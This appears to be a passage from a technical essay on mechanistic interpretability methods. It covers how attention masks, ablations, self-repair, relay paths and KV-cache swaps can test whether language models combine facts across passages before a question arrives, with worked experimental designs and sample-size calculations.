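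However, two-way attention probably also lets the passages attend to the question, because Huang and colleagues include the question in the input context and their new mask opens attention across that context. If so, the model can mark relevant facts in the passages even though the question comes last, as models did in the list experiments when the question came first. The improvement would then be weak evidence that the model combines facts before it sees the question. A mask that opened attention among the passages but still hid the question from them would distinguish between these explanations.

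Two-way attention also helps on tasks with no passages to combine. In *Segment-Based Attention Masking for GPTs*, seven models fine-tuned with two-way attention inside each block of the prompt gained 0.8 to 6.0 points on commonsense questions. Some of the improvement on multi-hop questions may therefore be a general benefit of letting tokens attend to the whole prompt.

An experimenter also cannot test whether an ordinary model would use the extra connections just by opening its mask. In the same paper, two Llama-3.2 models fine-tuned with the causal mask did far worse when tested with two-way attention. The 1-billion-parameter model fell from 63.3 per cent to zero, and the 3-billion-parameter model fell from 79.0 to 5.5. Models need training to use these connections, so the gains show what a model can learn to do with two-way attention but reveal little about how a standard model uses the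 attention it already has.

### The number of facts a model would have to combine

A model that combines facts before the question can't know which ones it will need, and the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of passages. With $n$ passages and $f$ facts in each, the number of pairs of facts from different passages is

$$f^2\,\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

A ten-passage prompt has 45 pairs of passages. If each passage holds five facts, there are 1,125 pairs of facts from different passages, and a two-hop question needs only one of those pairs. Longer chains of facts allow even more combinations.

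This count overstates the problem, because most pairs of facts have nothing to do with each other. A model could link only passages that mention the same name, which might leave a handful of pairs. Combining facts doesn't necessarily take extra time either, because a transformer runs every layer at every token anyway. The main constraint is therefore how much each token's vector can hold.

It is also wrong to assume that training never leads a model to compute something it will rarely need. Wu, Morris and Levine built a counterexample in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (2024). At each position $n$, their small transformer received a random number $x_n$ and a switch $z_n$, which was 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. It had to produce

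$$y_n=z_n\sum_{i=1}^{10}\sin(10x_{n-i})+(1-z_n)x_n$$

The model only had to repeat the current number when the switch was off, but it needed the sines of the ten previous numbers when the switch was on. Those sines are hard to compute all at once. It is easier to compute each one in advance, at the position of its own number, even though it doesn't help produce the output at that position.

The model learned to do this even when $p$ was 0.01, which gave each sine only a $1-0.99^{10}$ chance, or about 10 per cent, of being needed. So early integration is still possible even if most combinations go unused. But this task requires one stored value per position, while the number of possible pairs of facts grows much faster than the text.

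### Preparing for later tokens on purpose or by accident

Wu and colleagues used this task to distinguish two reasons why a token's vector may contain information that helps with later tokens. In pre-caching, the model computes the information because training rewards its usefulness for later tokens, even if it doesn't help predict the next one. In the other explanation, "breadcrumbs", the information helps predict the next token and happens to be useful later as well.

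In ordinary training, an error at a later token also changes how the model computes the vectors of earlier tokens. Wu and colleagues blocked this signal in what they call myopic training. Myopic models can still attend to earlier tokens, but training doesn't adjust the computation at those tokens to reduce errors at later ones. In the sine task with $p=0.01$, the error scaled by $p$ was 0.096 for the ordinary model and 1.10 for the myopic model. Always answering zero would have scored 1.26.

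The difference was much smaller for natural language. Among GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters, the ordinary model had a next-token prediction loss of 3.28 and the myopic one 3.40, where lower is better. A model that couldn't use earlier tokens at all had a loss of 5.33. The myopic model therefore kept most of the benefit of earlier text without any reward for preparing ahead, which favors the breadcrumbs explanation. But the gap grew with model size in a second experiment on models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, so the GPT-2 result may not hold for the larger models in the masking experiments.

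More recent evidence also favors accident, at least for information about the next few tokens. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, studied features of Gemma 2 2B, meaning directions in its internal vectors that tend to correspond to recognisable properties of the text. They removed one feature at a time at position $i$ and measured how much the model's predictions changed:

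$$Q=\frac{\text{total change in predictions after the next token}}{\text{change in the prediction of the next token}}$$

A high $Q$ suggests that the feature mainly serves later tokens. When a simple linear map was trained to predict tokens up to five places further ahead from the vector at position $i$, features with a high $Q$ contributed less to its predictions than features that mainly served the next token. So the model's vectors contain clues about upcoming text largely because similar information helps predict several tokens in a row.

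A second experiment in the same paper suggested the opposite. Rofin and colleagues trained very small models on children's stories and found a loss of 2.53 with ordinary training and 3.29 with myopic training, a far larger gap than in GPT-2. The different data may explain part of this. Their myopic training was also stricter, because it stopped later errors from adjusting the matrices that produce the keys and values of earlier tokens, which Wu and colleagues had allowed. But some preparation clearly develops only if training rewards it. In one of Rofin and colleagues' artificial tasks, which myopic models couldn't learn, each token had to record which token came before it for a later layer to use. The three-layer model in Guo and colleagues' experiment depends on the same kind of record, a copy of "Maren" stored at "Tromsø".

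Rofin and colleagues add a third way such information can arise. A transformer uses the same parameters at every position, so a computation it learns because it helps at some positions also runs at others where it has no immediate use. A model that has learned to connect two facts because this often helps it continue a biography might make the same connection between two search results.

None of these experiments tests early integration directly. The Gemma experiment covers preparation only a few tokens ahead, while a question may come thousands of tokens after the fact it asks about. If most preparation is accidental, models should mainly combine facts that help predict the passage they are reading. Knowing that Maren directed *The Salt Orchard* may help a model predict the rest of an article about her, but recording at "Tromsø" that the town is the birthplace of that film's director hardly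 helps it predict the next word. A passage-to-passage mask should then do more harm when the later passage continues the subject of the earlier one than when the two passages share only a name.

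## What a masking result can and cannot establish

When a mask leaves accuracy unchanged, the model can reach that score without the blocked connections, but it may still use them when they are available. Under a passage-to-passage mask, the question's tokens can still attend to Maren's name in one passage and her birthplace in the other, so a model that normally combines the facts early may answer just as well.

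If a model can answer correctly using either of two routes, blocking only one does not lower accuracy, so each route looks unnecessary when tested alone. Accuracy falls only when the experimenter blocks both. A fall in accuracy shows that the intervention mattered, but the mask may have removed something other than a fact the model needed to combine.

### Relay paths

Geva and colleagues list "information leakage" among the limitations of attention knockout. They reduce it by blocking attention across windows of neighbouring layers. Blocking every layer closes the direct connection between the source and the receiver, but a third token can still relay the content. This relay token has to come between them in the prompt and attend to the source in a lower layer than the one in which the receiver attends to the relay token. A token in an irrelevant passage can do this, and so can a full stop,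 a line break or a heading such as "Passage 7" if the mask doesn't cover it.

A result from Geva and colleagues on GPT-2 may be an example. They counted how often attention delivered the model's answer to the last token, meaning that in at least one layer the answer scored higher than every other token in the attention output there. This happened for 68.2 per cent of the queries, and for 30.2 per cent when the last token couldn't attend to the subject's name. In "Beats Music is owned by", the words "is owned" come after the name and can attend to it, so they could have passed its content on. Some of the 30.2 per cent may be guesses from the relation alone, since a phrase like "plays the sport of" leaves few options.

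In *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026) describe relay paths in models that answer questions about images. In Qwen3-VL-8B, they stopped the token that produces the answer from attending to the question in all 36 layers. With the question after the image, accuracy on 250 yes/no items fell from 58.8 to 53.2 per cent. The model could still use the question, because the answer token could attend to the punctuation and answer instructions that followed the question, and these could attend to the question itself. Abhinandan and colleagues therefore treat the 5.6 points as the contribution of the direct connection, not as a measure of how much the answer depends on the question.

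In the same prompts, blocking the answer token's attention to the image made no difference. The model may still have used the image, because information from it could have reached the answer token through the question's tokens, which came after the image. Accuracy also had little room to fall, since guessing on yes/no questions gives about 50 per cent.

Relay paths are a bigger problem for null results than for drops in performance. As Geva and colleagues point out, connections that prove critical when blocked are critical even if some information leaks around the block.

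### Compensation by other components

A model can also make up for a loss through components that seemed to do little before the intervention, which researchers call self-repair. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family. They replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output from other prompts, and measured the change in the predicted token's logit, the score that softmax turns into a probability. In their examples, when they removed a layer that had promoted the token, a later attention layer promoted it more strongly and late feed-forward networks lowered its logit less. At middle layers, these changes restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit, so a layer that contributes a lot in the intact model can look unimportant when removed.

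Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the effect for single attention heads in several model families, though it was incomplete and varied widely between tokens. They compared the change in the logit with the change in the head's direct effect (DE), which is what the head adds to the logit without going through later components:

$$\text{self-repair}=\Delta\text{logit}-\Delta\text{DE}$$

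If a head's direct effect falls by 0.5 and the logit falls by only 0.2, the model has repaired 0.3.

Possibly 30 per cent of this repair needs no response from any later head or feed-forward network. Before computing the logits, a model divides its final vector by a factor that grows with the vector's length. Removing a head tends to shorten the vector, so the smaller factor leaves the other contributions larger. If the factor is $S$ before the removal and $S'$ after it,

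$$\Delta\text{logit}=\left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit}+\frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

For example, if the logit is 15, the direct effect changes by −0.5 and the ratio $S/S'$ is 1.02, then the logit changes by $0.30-0.51=-0.21$. The 2 per cent rescaling offsets more than half of the loss.

The best-studied case is GPT-2 small completing "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three heads normally help copy the name to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three changes the model's preference for the right name, originally 2.57 logits, by only 0.28 because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the three together with the backups does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. *Copy Suppression* (2023) describes a second kind of compensation in the same task. Some heads normally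 lower the logits of names they attend to, and they attend less to those names once the copying heads are removed.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing in the model reacts to the damage. In the four models they studied, one or two neurons carried about half of the verdict on whether a statement was true or false. They changed the output of these neurons in steps and measured how much each of 81 later units contributed to the verdict. For 68 units, the contribution changed roughly linearly, with no threshold at which a backup switched on. Of these, 52 changed in the opposite direction to the key neurons. They conclude that such units already oppose the key neurons in the intact model, so weakening the neurons also weakens the opposition. They tested this mainly on one task with a one-word answer.

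Compensation can occur even when no component is deleted. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports it in a model whose heads remained active but had their weights stored at 4-bit precision.

These experiments changed heads, layers and neurons, not connections between passages, so they don't show how much compensation a passage-to-passage mask would cause. But such a mask could easily cause some. If the representation of "Tromsø" no longer includes the film's title, the heads that identify "the director of *The Salt Orchard*" could attend more strongly to the film passage.

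### When no single block removes the effect

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reviews evidence that transformer computations don't depend on one unique pathway. Experimenters who block one pathway at a time may therefore see no effect from any single block, which is also what they would see if the computation didn't depend on any of those pathways.

Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, ran into this problem with filler tokens, which are fixed sequences such as "1 2 3 4" placed between a question and its answer. The filler is the same for every question, yet it made Qwen3-235B somewhat better at multiplying four-digit numbers. To find out how, Baherwani and colleagues stopped the filler from attending to one part of the prompt at a time. These are the accuracies in per cent for prompts without solved examples:

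| What the filler couldn't attend to | No filler | Filler, no block | Filler with the block |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question | 42.1 | 50.4 | 49.5 |
| The system prompt (general instructions) | 40.2 | 48.7 | 47.9 |
| Other filler tokens | 42.0 | 50.8 | 48.1 |
| Everything before the filler | 41.8 | 47.2 | 48.8 |

More than two thirds of the gain survived every block, including the last row's joint block of the question and the system prompt. The joint block matters because in the first two rows the filler tokens could have relied on whichever of the two was not blocked. With both blocked, the filler tokens had no access to the numbers, so they can't have been working on the multiplication in this setting. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that the extra tokens may instead redistribute attention or shift positions.

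Such measurements can also be noisy. The table's third column appears to repeat one condition four times, yet the scores range from 47.2 to 50.8. Baherwani and colleagues also tested random numbers as filler, in prompts with ten solved examples. The gain without a block was only 0.8 to 3.6 points in that test, which is too small to trace through any particular connection.

### What else can lower accuracy

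Suppose the birth passage reads "She was born in Tromsø" and only the film passage names Maren. A mask between the two would lower accuracy on "Where was Ilse Maren born?", which doesn't mention the film, because the model could no longer tell who "She" refers to when processing that word. The mask would have removed useful information from an earlier passage, but that information is not an answer to a two-hop question worked out in advance.

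Interventions can also put the model into states it never reached in training, as isolated encoding does at passage boundaries. Ahmad and colleagues show that this can happen unevenly across prompts. For each true statement, they wrote a matching false one and used a neuron's outputs on the two as the ends of its natural range for that pair. Setting the neuron to zero, or to its average over the dataset, put it at a different point relative to that range for every pair, sometimes outside it, so the same intervention varied in strength from prompt to prompt.

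The share of attention that a mask removes differs from token to token. The average drop in accuracy therefore averages over both prompts in which the mask removed a little information and prompts in which it badly distorted the token's vector.

### Crossing two masks

By combining the passage-to-passage mask with a question-to-passage mask, an experiment can detect early integration even when the model doesn't need it. Suppose a prompt contains instructions, five passages that each name a film's director, five that each give one director's birthplace, and then the question about *The Salt Orchard*. The people, films and birthplaces are invented, and the model must answer with only the town's name.

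The passage-to-passage mask stops the birth passages from attending to the film passages. The question-to-passage mask stops the question, the formatting tokens after it and any generated tokens from attending to the film passages. The experimenter runs every question with neither mask, with each mask alone and with both. Guessing among the five towns gives 20 per cent. The accuracies below are invented to show what different models might do:

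| How the model works | Neither mask | Passage-to-passage only | Question-to-passage only | Both masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It joins the facts only at the question | 90 | 90 | 20 | 20 |
| It combines them early but can also join them at the question | 90 | 90 | 60 | 20 |
| It depends on early integration | 90 | 20 | 90 | 20 |
| It joins them only at the question, and the passage-to-passage mask does general damage | 90 | 84 | 20 | 20 |

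The first two models both stay at 90 per cent under the passage-to-passage mask alone. They differ when the question can't attend to the film passages. In the second model, the birth passages still hold enough information about the films for 60 per cent accuracy. Adding the passage-to-passage mask removes that information, and accuracy falls to 20 per cent. If the later passage holds the needed fact and the fact is also available to the question elsewhere, the passage-to-passage mask affects accuracy only when the question-to-passage mask is also on.

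The analysis needs two differences. Writing $A$ for accuracy, with subscripts for the masks in use ($P$ for passage-to-passage, $Q$ for question-to-passage), the cost of the passage-to-passage mask is

$$C_{\text{visible}}=A_{\text{none}}-A_{P},\qquad C_{\text{hidden}}=A_{Q}-A_{PQ}$$

$C_{\text{visible}}$ applies when the question can attend to the film passages, and $C_{\text{hidden}}$ applies when it can't. In the second row, $C_{\text{visible}}$ is 0 and $C_{\text{hidden}}$ is 40. The film passages add 70 points in total, from 20 to 90, so the birth passages preserve $40/70$, or about 57 per cent, of that gain.

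The interaction between the masks, $C_{\text{hidden}} - C_{\text{visible}}$, is 0, 40, 0 and −6 in the four rows. The interaction alone can't distinguish a model that joins facts only at the question from one that depends on early integration, so an experimenter should report both $C_{\text{hidden}}$ and $C_{\text{visible}}$. CAFE (Peng et al.) measured three of the four conditions for a single pair of gold passages, but not the one that combines the masks.

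Gong and colleagues use the same kind of comparison to find backup heads. They measure how much the output changes when they remove a head from the intact model, then measure it again with the main heads already removed. Removing a backup changes the output more the second time, while removing an irrelevant head has little effect either time. They prove that measurements of each head in the intact model can fail to distinguish backups from irrelevant heads. On the name-copying task, their comparison ranked a known backup above another head about 94 per cent of the time, compared with about 67 per cent for the best method based on the intact model.

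The question-to-passage mask should cover all five film passages. If it hid only the passage about *The Salt Orchard*, the model could still see who directed the other four films and pick the remaining director by elimination.

With both masks on, no token outside the film passages can attend to them. Apart from rounding, the model's output should then match its output for a prompt that omits those passages but keeps a gap in the position numbers. If the outputs differ, the mask has missed some tokens, perhaps a heading or a line break. This comparison directly checks for relay paths. The instructions must come first so that the prompt keeps its usual attention sink.

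In prompts from a dataset such as MuSiQue, irrelevant passages may appear between or after the gold ones. To keep those passages from relaying information from the earlier gold passage, the experimenter can block them from attending to it in all four conditions. A fifth run with no masks would show how much this blocking changes the model's accuracy.

### Controls

The experiment needs a control mask of equal size on irrelevant passages. The experimenter could add five such passages alongside the film passages and block attention to those instead. In a control of this kind, Abhinandan and colleagues blocked the answer token from attending to a random stretch of text as long as the question, and accuracy changed by less than a point.

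Matching the control passages by length may not be enough, because irrelevant passages may receive too little attention, as in CAFE. A better control would remove the same total attention weight, perhaps by blocking more passages. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) applies this principle to a vision model, comparing ordinary ablations with disturbances of the same size and position that are unrelated to what the removed block had computed. Compensation depended on what the ablation removed, not on the size of the disturbance. Gong and colleagues matched their controls by effect on the output. They searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 whose removal had the effect most similar to removing the three copying heads. With these sets, the score for finding backups fell from about 0.94 to 0.40, where chance is 0.5.

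Single-hop questions test whether masking causes general damage. With the same prompt and masks, "Where was Ilse Maren born?" needs only one birth passage, so the passage-to-passage mask should not reduce performance. If it does, the drop on the two-hop question must be larger than the single-hop drop to count as evidence of early integration. Every birth passage should give the person's full name so that the model can understand it without the film passages.

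The experimenter should also run both passage orders. With the birth passages first, early integration would have to add the town to the model's representations of the film passages, and the question-to-passage mask would block attention from the question to every mention of the towns. The model would have no list of towns to guess from, so even a modest number of right answers would show that information had moved between passages. A null result in this order wouldn't rule out early integration in the other, because the model might combine facts only in the passage that contains the answer.

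Using invented people and films keeps the closed-book score near zero. The experimenter should pair names, films and towns at random, and include several equally plausible towns for each person. Otherwise the model could match a Norwegian name to a Norwegian town without using the passages.

### How many questions the test needs

Every condition uses the same questions, so the analysis should count how many answers change in each direction, as with CAFE. McNemar's test compares the two counts, which should be about equal if the mask has no effect on average. Suppose that among 2,000 questions, 60 answers change from right to wrong and 40 from wrong to right. Accuracy falls by one percentage point, and chance alone would produce an imbalance at least this large about 6 per cent of the time. Abhinandan and colleagues used this test to compare prompt orders.

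The number of questions needed depends on the smallest effect worth detecting. Let $d$ be the true loss and $p$ the share of answers that change in either direction. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the loss at the usual 5 per cent significance level,

$$n\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,p}{d^2}$$

For a loss of two points, $d=0.02$, and the result depends on how many answers the mask disturbs:

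| Share of answers that change | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 980 |
| 10 per cent | 1,960 |
| 20 per cent | 3,920 |

Without pairing, two runs with accuracy near 60 per cent would need about 9,400 questions each.

A sample of this size also makes a null result more informative. If 10 per cent of 1,960 answers change and the gains and losses cancel out, the 95 per cent interval for the loss runs from about −1.4 to 1.4 points. The experimenter could then rule out a two-point loss from the mask, but not the possibility that the model normally combines the passages early and, when masked, combines them while processing the question instead.

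Detecting an interaction takes more questions because it is a difference between two differences. If 10 per cent of answers change in each comparison, and the changes are independent, detecting a two-point interaction takes about 3,920 questions. A pilot run could measure how many answers actually change. Large interactions can be detected with far fewer questions. With 250 items, Abhinandan and colleagues found that blocking the question lowered the score by 6.0 points more when the question came after the image than when it came before, with a p-value of about 0.006.

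### Swapping the later passages' cache

Crossing the masks can show that the birth passages hold usable information about the films, but not that the model uses that information when it can also attend to the film passages. Hiding the film passages may cause the question's tokens to use details in the birth passages that they wouldn't normally use.

To test for use, an experimenter can give the model two sources that disagree. Suppose the original prompt contains these facts, with the film passages first:

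- Ilse Maren directed *The Salt Orchard*, and Jonas Vik directed *The Glass Tide*.
- Maren was born in Tromsø, and Vik was born in Bergen.

A second prompt, the donor, swaps the two directors, so that Vik directed *The Salt Orchard* and Maren directed *The Glass Tide*. The birth passages have the same words in both prompts, and the same positions, because swapping the names doesn't change the total length of the film passages. Any difference between the two caches of the birth passages therefore comes from the film passages.

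The experimenter processes the passages of both prompts, replaces the KV cache of the original's birth passages with the donor's, and then asks where the director of *The Salt Orchard* was born. The original film passages support the answer Tromsø. If the donor's cache for the birth passages contains information about the film titles, that information supports the answer Bergen.

| What the birth passages carry | Answer if the question can attend to the film passages | Answer if it can't |
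|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the films | Tromsø | A guess |
| The films, but the model relies on the film passages | Tromsø | Bergen |
| The films, and the model relies on this information | Bergen | Bergen |

The run in the left-hand answer column tests what the model relies on when both sources are available, which neither mask can do. It also leaves every attention connection in place, so it doesn't inflate the weights of some by removing others. Every key and value comes from an ordinary prompt, although the model would never produce this combination by itself. Ahmad and colleagues use a similar swap between matched true and false statements, which keeps a neuron's activation within its natural range.

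Comparing the logits of "Bergen" and "Tromsø" would detect shifts too small to change the answer. The test also needs controls. A donor that differs only in an irrelevant detail, such as a film's length, should leave the answer unchanged, and the model should still answer "Tromsø" when asked directly where Maren was born. If the model combines facts while processing the question, swapping the film passages' cache instead should shift its answer toward "Bergen", which would confirm that a swap can change the answer.

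Even a change to "Bergen" would not show what the cache contains. Baherwani and colleagues raise this problem about their own swaps, in which they copied internal vectors from a prompt with one kind of filler into a prompt with another. Copying them in roughly the first 30 of 94 layers recovered over 90 per cent of the difference in accuracy, while copying them from layer 70 onward slightly reduced accuracy. They note that the early vectors may influence later computation without containing its result.

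In the film example, the birth passages might carry only an order label, such as "director of the first film", like the labels that Prakash and colleagues found in stories. A third prompt can test for this by keeping the original directors but putting the passage about *The Glass Tide* before the one about *The Salt Orchard*. If its birth-passage cache also changes the answer to "Bergen", the answer depends on the order of the films. If the answer stays "Tromsø", while the donor with swapped directors changes it, the birth passages carry information specific to the film.
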